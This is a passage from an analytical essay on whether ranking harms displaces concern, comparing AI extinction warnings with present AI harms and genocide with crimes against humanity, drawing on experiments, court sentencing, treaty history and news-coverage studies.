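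This may help to explain why Hoes and Gilardi's second and third studies disagree. Participants in Study 2 rated one randomly chosen statement about present harms, while those in Study 3 rated every statement. A contrast that lasts for only one rating would show up more clearly in Study 2. The contrast might also affect only how participants use the scale. Someone who has just read about extinction may keep the top of the scale for it and lower their rating of bias from nine to eight, while being as troubled by bias as before. Hoes and Gilardi do not test this explanation.

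Comparing two harms can also raise concern for the worse one without lowering concern for the lesser one. Leibovitch describes an experiment by Cass Sunstein, Daniel Kahneman and two colleagues in which people awarded damages for a personal injury and a financial fraud. People who judged the injury alone typically awarded $1 million. When people judged the two cases together, the award for the injury rose to $2.25 million and the award for the fraud hardly changed, so the fraud victim's share of the total fell.

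### What judges do after sentencing a murderer

Students in a laboratory have little at stake, so studies of real judges are better evidence, though two of the best known found opposite results.

In earlier work on courts in Pennsylvania, Leibovitch found that judges whose first cases were relatively mild later sentenced more harshly than judges who began with serious crimes. Judges got their cases by chance, so the difference is unlikely to come from their temperaments. Leibovitch concludes that judges compare each defendant with the others they see, so in a court that handles only minor offences, some of those offences come to look grave.

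Srinivasan (2023), in *Judicial Scarring*, studied 117,915 sentences given by 56 judges in Cook County, which includes Chicago, between 2011 and 2022. He compared judges who had just sentenced someone for first-degree murder with colleagues in the same courthouse who had not. Over the ten days after the murder sentencing, the first group gave other defendants sentences that were 97 days longer, a rise of 13%. Those sentences should have been shorter if murder made other crimes look mild. Srinivasan notes that the laboratory experiment closest to his setting, Pepitone and DiNubile (1976), found the opposite of his result.

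He attributes the effect to anchoring, though he cannot rule out other explanations. On this account, the judge starts from the long sentence for murder and does not move far enough from it in the next case. The effect was larger for defendants of the same race as the murderer and for those facing more serious charges, so a murder seems to affect sentences most in cases that remind the judge of it. By analogy, an extinction warning might make people harsher about a dangerous chatbot failure but have no effect on their view of a biased hiring tool.

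The two studies can both be right because they cover different lengths of time. A single murder may make a judge more severe for ten days, while years of grave cases may slowly change what the same judge considers grave. Critics of ranking mostly worry about something like this slower change. People who study or prosecute genocide throughout their careers may come to find an ordinary massacre unremarkable, and a fifteen-minute experiment could not detect that.

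### Whether worry is limited

The distraction claim assumes that attention is scarce. Similarly, the finite pool of worry theory in psychology holds that people have only a limited capacity to worry, so when they worry more about one threat, they must worry less about others. Researchers developed the theory to explain why concern for the environment rises and falls, and some found support for it in the decline in worry about the climate after the 2008 recession.

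The COVID-19 pandemic was a much harder test. For *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, after three months of lockdown. On three of four measures, people thought climate change was as serious as before. Their average rating of its seriousness for themselves and their families, the fourth measure, fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. When asked which was the bigger threat to the world's future, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose COVID-19.

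Attention to climate change, measured by its share of tweets, fell by more than half early in the pandemic, while people's belief that it is serious hardly changed. In the year before the pandemic, 0.145% of tweets from the United Kingdom contained the word "climate", and from March to August 2020 only 0.064% did. Part of this fall could have come from people tweeting more about everything else.

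The study has no comparison group of Britons unaffected by the pandemic. Large climate protests and the Australian wildfires took place between the two surveys, and they may have raised concern about climate change by about as much as COVID-19 lowered it. Evensen and colleagues think this unlikely, because few respondents had joined the protests, and those who had heard of these events had not changed their views more than those who hadn't.

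Bosetti and Weber's *Examining evidence for the finite pool of worry* distinguishes the hypothesis that people have a limited pool of worry from the hypothesis that they have a limited pool of attention. Re.Climate's *Finding Hope in a Time of Crisis* says that research has found no conclusive evidence of a limit on worry, but that there may be a limit on attention. It adds that a survey in wartime Ukraine, reported in Błaszczyk and Dyczek's *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (2025), also challenges the theory about worry. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, however, calls the evidence mixed and cites studies in which worry about the climate declined during the pandemic and during armed conflicts.

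Support for policy may be easier to displace than worry is. King's College London's *Short-term priorities can 'crowd out' support for climate policies* (2024) reports that immediate crises can reduce public support for costly measures against climate change. Someone may still fear floods but not want to pay for flood defences during a recession. The answers on AI policy that Hoes and Gilardi collected could show whether extinction warnings have a similar effect.

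In all this research, though, a more immediate threat, such as a pandemic, war or recession, reduces concern about a danger that will do most of its damage later. For the distraction claim to hold, a speculative danger would have to reduce concern about harm people can already see. If public concern about AI follows the same pattern as concern about the climate, job losses and fraud are more likely to reduce concern about extinction than the other way around.

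### What five headlines cannot show about institutions

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a 2026 review, accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against a simple version of the distraction claim, in which individual readers become less concerned about other harms. The review points out that the result leaves open what happens to political agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms harder to see.

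An institution can neglect a harm even when its members care about it as much as before. For example, a parliamentary committee may have time for only one AI bill, and a survey of its members would show no drop in concern for the harms that bill leaves out. The experiments asked people to rate harms without having to give up action on one to address another, so they did not test this kind of choice.

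Participants also read only five headlines and answered questions straight afterwards, whereas officials have been hearing extinction warnings since 2023. Repetition might weaken the warnings' effect, or it might gradually change which problems a ministry hires people to work on. The average response of thousands of ordinary participants is also weak evidence of how the few dozen people who decide a foundation's or regulator's budget would respond. If even a handful of them changed their priorities, spending could change substantially without any change in public opinion.

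### The word "genocide" in a news story

No experiment on genocide exactly matches Hoes and Gilardi's. In the closest one, run in October 2009, Benjamin Valentino, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, and Ethan Weinberg tested whether the word "genocide" changes how Americans react to a massacre. They describe the results in *Naming crimes*, published by OpenGlobalRights.

In one experiment, 300 people each read one of two versions of an invented news story about the Democratic Republic of Congo. In both, rebels from an ethnic minority had killed 20 police officers, and the government had responded by cracking down on civilians it suspected of helping the rebels. The Red Cross estimated that 20,000 civilians had died in three months. In one version, an American spokesman and the UN Secretary-General condemned the deliberate killing of civilians, while in the other they called it genocide.

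| Should the violence be called genocide? | Story without the word | Story with the word |
|---|---|---|
| Probably | 51% | 39% |
| Definitely | 26% | 41% |
| Total | 77% | 80% |

The word "genocide" made readers surer that they were reading about genocide, but it had little effect on their other answers. Readers of the "genocide" version were slightly more inclined to call the perpetrators evil, to see the victims as innocent and to support intervention, but none of these differences was significant or exceeded 0.3 points on a six-point scale. The word did not increase support even for an easy response such as freezing trade.

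The small difference is only weak evidence against Moses's view that people are less shocked by killing they do not recognise as genocide, or Akçam's view that the word is the victims' strongest weapon. In the control group, 77% already thought that the word probably or definitely fitted. The experiment therefore mostly compared people who were fairly sure they were reading about genocide with people who were a little surer, and one would expect a small difference between them even if recognition mattered a great deal.

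The experiment was also small. It had a 94% chance of detecting a difference of half a point, which implies only about a 40% chance of detecting a difference of a quarter of a point. Most of the differences it found were about a quarter of a point. They may have been real, though too small to win over a reluctant public.

One result is harder to reconcile with Moses's argument that a people with rebels among its members looks less innocent, so that killing them looks like war. In this story the rebels had struck first, and most readers still thought it was genocide. In the same survey, over 70% agreed that the word applies when a government tries to kill large numbers of innocent civilians of one racial group to defeat a rebellion by some of the group's members. Ordinary Americans seem to define genocide more broadly than Moses thinks the public does, although governments and courts may still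 use the narrow definition.

The results count less against Akçam's position, because participants were given the story to read, while in real life an editor has to choose it first. The word "genocide" may get an atrocity onto the front page, as Moses thinks it did for the Yazidis, without changing the feelings of anyone who would have read the story anyway.

Neither group read that the killings were war crimes, or that investigators had looked for genocide and not found it. A threshold effect would be most likely in the second case, which occurred with Darfur, in western Sudan. The American Secretary of State called the violence there genocide in September 2004. The following January, a UN report concluded that there had been crimes against humanity but that the evidence did not support a charge of genocide. Someone who read only the finding on genocide might have been reassured.

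A newer experiment addresses part of this question. *The Public Opinion of Genocide*, on the programme of an American conference in April 2026, gives people the same account of a crisis but calls it "genocide", "war crimes" or "war". The published summary describes this design but gives no results. If people reacted to "war crimes" much as they did to "war", and far more strongly to "genocide", that would suggest that the lesser legal category does little to raise public concern.

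Even that result would show extra concern for genocide, not reduced concern for war crimes. In a closer equivalent to Hoes and Gilardi's design, one group would read about a genocide and another would read nothing, and researchers would then ask both about a massacre elsewhere.

### How widely Americans apply the word

Moses's argument also depends on which killings people leave outside the category. A July 2026 survey of 505 American adults by JCFA, a research centre in Jerusalem, asked about eight cases without defining genocide. Of the respondents, 78% agreed that Nazi Germany was guilty of it against the Jews of Europe, and 64% agreed about the United States' treatment of Native Americans. The figures were 63% for Russia's invasion of Ukraine and 55% for Israel's campaign in Gaza. Fewer agreed about the American war in Vietnam (41%), one of Moses's main examples of killing that the concept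 hides, or the Allied bombing of Germany (31%).

JCFA does not say who funded the survey, and its summary advises governments on how to answer accusations of genocide. JCFA interprets the results as showing that the public has diluted the word by applying it to heavy civilian losses in general. The survey's method may have exaggerated this broad use of the word. Participants considered Gaza first and then said how far they agreed that each party was "guilty", and some people tend to agree with any statement in a survey. The 78% figure for the Holocaust also suggests that some participants answered carelessly or held back, because it is hard to believe that a fifth of Americans have considered the matter and are unconvinced.

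Still, if even a third of the public applies the word "genocide" to bombing that no court has called genocide, the public excludes fewer killings from the category than the law does. A threshold effect on public opinion would then be weaker than Moses supposes. Diplomats and judges use the legal definition, so the effect on them could still be as strong as he supposes.

The Institute for Governance and Civics (2025) at Florida State University objects to the usual polling question, which asks whether Israel is "committing genocide" without mentioning intent. Someone who answers yes may mean that Israel intends to destroy a people, which is part of the legal definition, or only that a great many civilians have died. People who give the same answer could want very different things from their government.

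Politics also strongly influences who uses the word. In an AP-NORC poll after the October 2025 ceasefire, 52% of Democrats and 13% of Republicans said that Israel had committed genocide. In a YouGov poll in November 2023, a month after the Hamas attack, 34% of Americans considered Arabs in Gaza victims of genocide and 39% said the same of Jewish people in Israel, according to the news site Mahoning Matters. Many people may decide whom they sympathise with before they choose the word. If so, people who call a killing genocide could report more concern about it in surveys even though the word had not increased their concern.

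The same problem affects what seems to be the clearest evidence that the word "genocide" matters. Verasight's *Nearly eight-in-ten Americans say the U.S. should act against genocide* reports a self-funded poll from September 2025. Of the 1,000 people who answered the question, 79% said the United States has an obligation to act against an ongoing genocide, though only 28% wanted it to use all necessary means. Verasight did not ask about obligations to victims of crimes against humanity, so the poll cannot show how much of the 79% is a response to the word "genocide" and how much is a wish to stop mass killing of any kind.

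## What scholarship, courts and treaties show about crimes ranked below genocide

Historians and prosecutors may spend years on a single massacre or defendant, so if a ranking of crimes influenced their choices, the effect should be visible in journals, judgments and treaties. If ranking genocide as the worst crime has the effects Moses describes, those records should rarely cover crimes against humanity and war crimes, or should treat them as minor.

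### Which killings genocide scholars study

Bachman (2020), in *Cases Studied in Genocide Studies and Prevention and Journal of Genocide Research*, classified every original research article that the *Journal of Genocide Research* published from 1999 to 2018 and *Genocide Studies and Prevention* from 2006 to 2018. For each article he recorded the case, its place in the field's "canon" of recognised genocides, the method of killing and the type of government responsible. He concludes that particular ideas about what genocide is and which governments commit it still dominate the field.

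The finding about governments is the most relevant to Moses's argument. Scholars who associate genocide with certain kinds of regime will be slower to look for it elsewhere, such as in a democracy's blockade or bombing campaign. Bachman and Brito Ruiz (2025) later collected cases that scholars in the field had marginalized or forgotten in *A Modern History of Forgotten Genocides and Mass Atrocities*. The book's first chapter is about the French conquest of Algeria between 1830 and 1847.

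In *Fallacies of the comparative genocide paradigm*, the sociologist Martin Shaw writes that scholars have to add each new genocide to the canon "painstakingly", often after political campaigning as well as research. The campaign for recognition of the Armenian genocide is the model for others. A massacre may therefore be missing from the journals because its survivors had no organised diaspora to campaign for them, not because fewer people died.

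None of this can show whether research on other atrocities shrank. Bachman's count measures how scholars divide their attention among possible genocides. To find displacement, we would need to know what the same scholars would have studied if the field had never existed, and some might never have studied mass violence at all. The older of the two journals began only in 1999, so there is no earlier period for comparison.

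A genocide journal can also publish work on lesser crimes. The International Network of Genocide Scholars lists crimes against humanity, war crimes and violence against civilians among the subjects of the *Journal of Genocide Research*. A historian of bombing might find it easier to publish there than in a general history journal. If so, the growth of genocide studies has helped her.

Much research on the killing of civilians takes place outside genocide studies. Benjamin Valentino, who co-ran the experiment on the word "genocide", wrote a 2004 book about "mass killing", which he defined as at least 50,000 intentional civilian deaths within five years, whatever group the victims belonged to. In 2011 the political scientists Matthew Kocher, Thomas Pepinsky and Stathis Kalyvas published a study of American bombing in South Vietnam, one of Moses's main examples of neglected killing. They found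 that bombing villages tended to strengthen the communist insurgents' control of them. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program in Sweden counts the civilians whom governments and armed groups have deliberately killed each year since 1989, whether or not the killing was genocide. It separates these deaths from civilian deaths in the course of fighting, so its figures still depend on intent, though not on genocidal intent.

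These examples show that the neglect is not total, but not how extensive it is. A better test would count articles on bombing, blockade and famine in conflict and human rights journals from about 1980, and check whether the number fell below its earlier trend when genocide studies expanded in the 1990s. Even then, it would be hard to separate the effect of the new field from that of the end of the Cold War, which changed both the wars there were to study and the archives scholars could use.

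### How courts rank the crimes

Judges have explicitly endorsed the ranking. In September 1998 the UN tribunal for Rwanda sentenced Jean Kambanda, prime minister during the genocide, to life imprisonment. The judges called genocide "the crime of crimes" and said they had to take this into account in the sentence. They also described war crimes as lesser crimes than genocide or crimes against humanity.

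The tribunal's appeals judges soon qualified this. Clément Kayishema, a former regional governor, appealed against his life sentence partly because the trial judges had called genocide the "crime of crimes". In June 2001 the appeals judges upheld the sentence, but said that there was "no hierarchy of crimes" in the tribunal's statute and that every crime it covered could carry the same penalty.

Sentences nevertheless tend to follow the popular ranking. *International Sentencing Facts and Figures* (2011), by Barbora Holá, Alette Smeulers and Catrien Bijleveld, compared sentences at the international tribunals for Rwanda and the former Yugoslavia. On average, judges gave the longest sentences for genocide, shorter ones for crimes against humanity and the shortest for war crimes. But most of the genocide convictions came from Rwanda, where perpetrators killed at least half a million people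 in about a hundred days and many of the defendants had held high office. The judges could have given longer sentences because of the scale of the killing or the defendants' power, rather than because the crime was genocide.

Individual sentences for genocide and for crimes ranked below it overlap a great deal. Georges Ruggiu, a Belgian radio presenter who pleaded guilty to inciting genocide in Rwanda, got 12 years. Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo, was never charged with genocide but got life for crimes against humanity and war crimes. In Cambodia, a UN-backed court gave two Khmer Rouge leaders life sentences for crimes against humanity in 2014. Four years later it also convicted them of genocide against minorities, which could not lengthen their time in prison. Most of the regime's victims belonged to the Khmer majority, and the men were convicted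 of crimes against humanity for those deaths.

International prosecutors have actively pursued the lower-ranked crimes. The Yugoslavia tribunal sentenced about 90 people, and only seven had genocide convictions that survived appeal, all for the 1995 massacre at Srebrenica. Charles Taylor, the former president of Liberia, was sentenced to 50 years for atrocities in Sierra Leone by a court that had no power to try genocide. By the end of 2025, every atrocity conviction at the International Criminal Court (ICC) had been for war crimes or crimes against humanity.

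This is good evidence that crimes below genocide don't go unpunished because they are not genocide, but weaker evidence that courts give them enough attention. Genocidal intent is hard to prove, so prosecutors who want a conviction have a reason to choose another charge. The few hundred international defendants are also a tiny fraction of the people who have committed atrocities.

These figures also leave out the deaths that trouble Moses most, those that the law may permit. After NATO bombed Yugoslavia in 1999, killing roughly 500 civilians, a committee advised the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor not to open an investigation, and she followed the advice. The distinction between a war crime and a lawful attack kept NATO's commanders out of court, and that distinction would be the same if nobody had ever coined the word "genocide".

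### Darfur in 2004 and 2005

The conflict in Darfur is a better test of the threshold effect, because the UN investigated a possible genocide there and did not find one. Rebels in this western region of Sudan took up arms in 2003, and the government and its allied Janjaweed militias responded by attacking villages of the rebels' ethnic groups. The US House of Representatives declared in July 2004 that this was genocide. OpenGlobalRights recounts that advocates of the word "genocide" thought it would create a moral duty to act, while critics thought it hid the complexity of the war. Both sides believed that the fate of people in Darfur depended on the outcome of the debate.

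When Secretary of State Colin Powell agreed in September that the killings were genocide, he told senators that "no new action is dictated by this determination". The Genocide Convention requires states to prevent genocide, but the American government held that it was already doing what it could.

That month the Security Council asked for an international commission of inquiry, which the Italian judge Antonio Cassese chaired. The commission reported in January 2005 that Sudan's government had not pursued a policy of genocide. In its view, those who planned the attacks mainly wanted to drive people from their homes as a way of fighting the rebels. It left open whether some individuals had acted with genocidal intent. But it warned that the crimes against humanity and war crimes in Darfur "may be no less serious and heinous than genocide".

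The warning had mixed success. Before the UN published the report, Sudan's foreign minister told reporters that it contained no finding of genocide. The *New York Times* headline, "U.N. Finds Crimes, Not Genocide in Darfur", mentioned both findings but presented the crimes as less than genocide.

Governments pursued the case despite the finding. The commission had recommended sending it to the ICC, and on 31 March 2005 the Security Council did so by eleven votes to none, with four abstentions. This was the Council's first referral to the court. The United States, which had called the killing genocide, abstained because it objected to the ICC, while several governments that had not called it genocide voted for the referral.

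A finding of genocide might still have led to more, such as an earlier or larger peacekeeping force, but later events in the case give little sign of that. In March 2009 the ICC issued a warrant for Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, for crimes against humanity and war crimes, and in July 2010 it issued a second warrant, for genocide. Within two months of the second warrant he visited Chad and Kenya. Both were members of the court and had a duty to arrest him, but neither did.

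The first conviction came twenty years after the referral. In October 2025 the court found the Janjaweed leader known as Ali Kushayb guilty on 27 counts of crimes against humanity and war crimes, and in December it sentenced him to 20 years. The delay is a serious failure of justice, but the rank of genocide probably did not cause it, because Sudan refused for years to hand over suspects, whatever the charge.

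### Sudan since 2023

War broke out again in April 2023, this time between Sudan's army and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group that grew out of the Janjaweed. In December 2023 the American government found that both sides had committed war crimes and that the RSF had also committed crimes against humanity and ethnic cleansing. In January 2025 it found that the RSF and its allies had committed genocide. Both findings came from the same government and covered the RSF's conduct in the same war, so we can compare what followed each.

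Aid is the easiest response to measure, because the UN publishes how much it requests and receives. Donors supplied about two-thirds of the $2.7 billion it requested for Sudan in 2024 and well under half of the $4.2 billion it requested for 2025. The share fell much more than the amount did, because the second request was far larger. Neither figure is evidence that the word "genocide" led donors to give more.

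The comparison is flawed because Donald Trump returned to the presidency less than two weeks after the genocide finding and froze most foreign aid from the United States, which had been Sudan's largest donor. Without the finding, donors might have given even less. We can conclude only that the label was too weak to outweigh a change of government in Washington.

The finding did not make Sudan a leading story for long either. Coverage surged in late October 2025, when the RSF captured El Fasher and killed large numbers of civilians, and some of the killings were caught on video. The genocide finding was more than nine months old by then, so the surge owed more to the massacre and the footage of it than to the legal label.

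Darfur had drawn far more public interest in the 2000s, when campaigners held mass rallies in American cities. The accusation of genocide was central to that campaign, but so were celebrities, churches and student groups. The same accusation about the same region had much less effect without such organisation. This counts against Akçam's view that the word "genocide" is the victims' strongest weapon, and against Moses's view that it explains why the Yazidis made headlines. If the word attracts so little attention by itself, it is unlikely to take much away from other atrocities.

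### The International Court of Justice and the duty to plead genocide

A government that wants the International Court of Justice to rule on a massacre abroad often has to allege genocide, even if another crime would fit the facts better. The court can hear a dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and many states have accepted it in advance only under particular treaties. The Genocide Convention has a clause that sends disputes to the court, but there is no general treaty on crimes against humanity with such a clause.

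Bosnia's case against Serbia shows that a court limited to ruling on genocide can leave other atrocities without a ruling. About 100,000 people died in the Bosnian war of 1992 to 1995. In 2007 the International Court of Justice accepted that there had been massive killings and atrocities across the country, but said it had no power to rule on breaches of international law that did not amount to genocide. Martin (2026) notes in *The Meaning of Genocide (Part I)* that the court found genocidal intent proven only for Srebrenica, and not at all in a later case between Croatia and Serbia.

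The International Court of Justice did not rule on Serbia's responsibility for most of the killings in Bosnia because it did not find that they were genocide. This is at least partly a threshold effect. The Yugoslavia tribunal filled some of the gap by trying individuals for the same events. But a criminal conviction does not establish that a state owes its victims compensation, and no other international court could decide that for Bosnia as a whole.

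In the Myanmar case, the court required "fully conclusive" evidence and kept its "only reasonable inference" rule for genocidal intent. The rule can be met even if the perpetrators also had other aims, and Klamberg (2026) explains in *The Only Reasonable Inference* that the majority and the dissenters agreed on this. For example, an army might want to drive some villagers across a border as well as destroy the community they belong to.

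The International Court of Justice grouped its evidence of intent under four headings: the general context, including forced displacement and discriminatory laws; the selective targeting of Rohingya villages and victims; acts that attacked the foundations of the group, including sexual violence and the targeting of children; and the systematic nature and scale of the violence. Forced displacement can itself be a crime against humanity, and here it also served as evidence of genocide.

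In *Gambia v. Myanmar: The Bottom Line* (2026), the international lawyer Marko Milanovic thinks the court kept its definition of genocide within reasonable limits but became more flexible about evidence. The dissenters complained, much as Cohen and Shany do, that the result blurs the line between genocide and crimes against humanity. If future judges follow the majority, more massacres will count as genocide. That would help the victims, but it would also give governments more reason to call every massacre genocide, a habit Moses objects to.

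Because the court found genocide, Myanmar must let displaced Rohingya return safely and give back what they lost or an equivalent, with money making up any shortfall, according to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*. Within two years it must report to the court on its progress with restitution and the compensation it offers. Without a finding of genocide, the court could not have treated the same destruction as a crime against humanity instead. In a separate ICC case, the prosecutor applied in November 2024 for a warrant against Myanmar's military leader, Min Aung Hlaing, for the crimes against humanity of deportation and persecution. That case could lead to his imprisonment but could not hold the state of Myanmar responsible.

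In EJIL: Talk!'s *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (2026), Milanovic argues that the court's demanding standard of proof would apply equally to crimes against humanity and war crimes. If he is right, genocide is harder to establish because its definition requires an additional intent, not because judges demand stronger proof for the "crime of crimes".

Milanovic also welcomes the court's confirmation that a killing can count towards genocide even if the laws of war permit it, which bears on Moses's claim about licensed killing. An air strike that passes the test for incidental civilian deaths could therefore still be part of a genocide, provided those behind it intend to destroy the group. This removes one possible defence, but it does not extend to civilian deaths that an attacker foresees and accepts without that intent.

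### The missing treaty on crimes against humanity

States negotiated the Genocide Convention in two years. Nearly eight decades later, they are still working on an equivalent treaty for crimes against humanity, even though prosecutors used that charge at Nuremberg before any genocide treaty existed. Martin notes the irony that Lemkin's concept of genocide lost to crimes against humanity in the courtroom but got its treaty first.

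The UN's International Law Commission, a body of legal experts, completed a draft treaty in 2019. Wetzel (2026), in *In Ergänzung zu Rom*, describes five years of stagnation, which ended in December 2024 when the General Assembly agreed to open formal negotiations. It scheduled the main conference for 2028 and 2029. By June 2026 there were 64 proposed amendments, of which only two list disability as a specific protected category, according to Lord, McInnes and colleagues (2026), in *Will the Crimes Against Humanity Convention Address Disability?*

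The General Assembly's legal committee debated the conference on 12 and 13 October. The International Commission of Jurists' *ICJ and Partners Call for Inclusive Civil Society Participation in Negotiations* (2026), prepared for that debate, argued for letting campaigners and other outside groups take part in the negotiations. In *Hope*, Sadat and Radhakrishnan (2026) warn that the treaty will be strong and effective only if its supporters redouble their efforts.

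The dates do not fit well with the idea that neglect of a lower-ranked crime explains the long delay in adopting a treaty on crimes against humanity. Genocide got its treaty in 1948, when aggression was still considered the gravest international crime. Genocide's rank therefore cannot have been the reason for the treaty, which helped to create that rank. War crimes, which usually come last in the popular ranking, got the Geneva Conventions only a year later. If states wrote treaties in order of gravity, crimes against humanity should have got one before war crimes did.

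Self-interest explains the order better. Moses himself argues that the Genocide Convention was narrow enough for states to sign without expecting it to apply to them. Armies had their own reasons to want rules that protected captured soldiers. Many more governments have something to fear from a ban on crimes against humanity, which cover what a government does to its own citizens in peacetime, including imprisonment, torture and persecution of political opponents.

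The work has also been slow because the legal committee traditionally decides by consensus, so a few reluctant states can hold up the rest. The Rome Statute defined crimes against humanity in 1998, which made another treaty seem less urgent to some governments. States have also adopted separate treaties on several of the acts that count as crimes against humanity, including apartheid in 1973, torture in 1984 and enforced disappearance in 2006, so the gap is narrower than the absence of a single convention suggests.

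Genocide's rank could still have made the delay easier to tolerate. A government under pressure to act against atrocities can point to the Genocide Convention and say that it already covers the worst of them. That would be a threshold effect, but it is hard to tell apart from reluctance, because a government that feared prosecution would have found another excuse.

The proposed treaty could fill much of this gap, whatever caused it. Gutoman (2026), in *Rights groups support proposed treaty on crimes against humanity*, quotes a supporter who says that states would have to take "concrete measures to prevent" these crimes as well as prosecute them. The 2019 draft would also let one state take another to the International Court of Justice, so a state in Bosnia's position could get a ruling on killings it could not prove were genocide. But the draft allows states to opt out of that clause. In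 2025, Sudan accused the United Arab Emirates of complicity in genocide for arming the RSF, which the Emirates denied. The court dismissed the case within two months because the Emirates had never accepted the equivalent clause in the Genocide Convention.

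## What news coverage, searches, research and funding show about ordinary AI harms

Records of attention to AI's harms go back only a few years, and most of the useful counts end in 2024 or 2025. These records are fairly good evidence of the level and share of attention that ordinary harms get, but much weaker evidence of what those harms would have got without the extinction warnings.

### Extinction's place in the news

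If extinction warnings dominated news about AI, they should appear often in a large sample of articles. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, gathered English-language articles that national news sites in 27 countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to find the articles that described harm from AI, then summarise and categorise each harm. That left 16,312 articles.

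| Kind of risk | Examples | Share of articles |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Job losses, election misinformation | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Privacy violations, discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Over-reliance on AI, damage to self-worth | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Images of child abuse, fabricated nudity | 8.29% |
| Existential | Extinction, loss of control over AI | 7.24% |
| Environmental | Energy and water use | 1.86% |

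The shares add up to more than 100% because one article can report several risks. A story about job losses that quotes one warning of extinction counts in two rows. The share of articles mainly about extinction is therefore at most 7.24%.

When checked against human coders, the model scored 0.60 out of 1 on a measure of accuracy, and the researchers kept only the six categories in which it had found at least 70% of the relevant cases. Even if it missed 30% of the existential cases and added no false ones, the true share would be only about 10%. A bigger problem is that the team could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles it wanted, partly because many were behind paywalls. Paywalled newspapers may cover extinction more or less often than free ones.

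Not every ordinary harm got much coverage. Environmental damage appeared in far fewer articles than extinction did, and the gap was wider in right-leaning outlets, where the figures were 0.7% for environmental damage and 9.1% for extinction. People worried about data centres' water use therefore have more reason to complain of neglect than those worried about jobs.

In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos sorted 12,385 articles from six countries into seven categories. The one that covers inequality, jobs and the environment appeared in 37.3% of American articles, 44.6% of South African ones and 25.1% of Israeli ones. Extinction falls under "AI system safety, failures, & limitations", a category that also includes chatbots whose safeguards break easily and that appeared in 20.0% of American articles. The two studies cover the same months,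 so the difference between this 20.0% and the earlier 7.24% reflects a wider category, not growth in extinction coverage.

### Coverage before and after ChatGPT

We need dated counts, rather than an average over almost three years, to tell whether coverage of ordinary harms fell when extinction became a popular subject. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) compared articles from 18 popular free news sites in the six months before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and the six months after. Articles mentioning AI rose from 132 a month to 842, and the share containing language about danger, such as "risk" or "warning", rose from 37.7% to 44.8%.

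Multiplying the two gives about 50 articles a month with such language before the release and about 377 after it. Their number rose more than sevenfold, although their share rose by less than a fifth.

Two annotators then read 400 sentences containing language about danger. One judged that AI was the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other's figures were similar. Mentions of vague or unspecified threats roughly doubled, to about 30% of the sentences. Mentions of specific dangers, such as fraud committed with AI, also increased, so the vague threats did not replace them. Not every vague threat is a threat of extinction, though. The sample also ends on 31 May 2023, the day after the Center for AI Safety published its statement, so it misses nearly all the coverage that followed.

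A small Swedish study, *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024), runs a few months longer and separates the two kinds of risk more clearly. It covers 74 opinion articles about AI that Swedish newspapers printed between 2000 and October 2023. It classes 31 as being about short-term risk, 11 as being about long-term risk, which included existential threats, and 32 as being about no risk. After ChatGPT's release, articles on short-term risk increased most, and those on long-term risk increased more modestly. Politicians wrote none of the 11 long-term articles. One mathematician wrote four of them, so a single writer had a large effect on the count.

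The Swedish sample also includes a February 2023 article in the newspaper *Göteborgs-Posten* that accused leading AI companies of playing Russian roulette. Six days later the paper ran another article, co-written by one of the study's authors, under a title that means "Scaremongering about AI hides the real problems". If the second article was a reply, the first article's extinction warning led the paper to print more about present harms, at least that week.

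### What has changed by 2026

Extinction has since become much bigger news. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (September 2026) reported that a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, had drawn over 110 million views on X. Coxon accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, publicly backed him and put the odds of human extinction within ten years at over 10%. The 7.24% figure for 2022 to 2024 is probably too low for the months since then.

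Few counts cover 2026, and *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) reports that there is still relatively little large-scale research on how people discuss AI. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026), a study of three leading American dailies, finds that they emphasise everyday uses and current impacts over speculative futures. For *Perceptions of AI* (2026), the media-analysis firm CARMA examined 6,006 articles from the first half of 2026. The report's stated aims include looking more closely at military uses of AI and a backlash among young people, but not comparing extinction with other harms.

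The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, keeps the nearest thing to a running count of harms from AI. It has logged nearly 19,000 incidents and hazards from news reports. It notes that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news, the same pattern as in the invented newspaper example.

The missing share may well have gone to industry news rather than to extinction. "All AI news" includes product launches, share prices and company deals, which have multiplied too. Industry news already filled much of the space before extinction warnings became common. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* describes a 2018 study of British coverage in which nearly 60% of articles were tied to companies' products, initiatives or announcements.

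Ordinary harms also compete with one another for attention. In *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026), the OECD divides reported incidents into 14 themes, including child safety, privacy and cyberattacks, and finds that some have grown as a share of the total while others have shrunk. If privacy's share is falling, the reason may be a rise in reports of deepfakes.

Such records need careful handling because they depend on what somebody chose to collect. The AI Incident Database (2026) warns in its mid-2026 roundup that a cluster of reports from Kosovo does not measure how often harm occurred there. An editor had noticed reports of manipulated media around an election and searched for more.

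Coxon's post would make a useful test of whether coverage of extinction displaces coverage of other AI harms. Its timing had nothing to do with how much fraud or how many deepfakes there were, so researchers could count stories about those harms in the weeks before and after it. If extinction does displace other coverage, the drop should be larger at newspapers with one AI reporter than at newspapers with ten.

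### Grunewald's test of displacement

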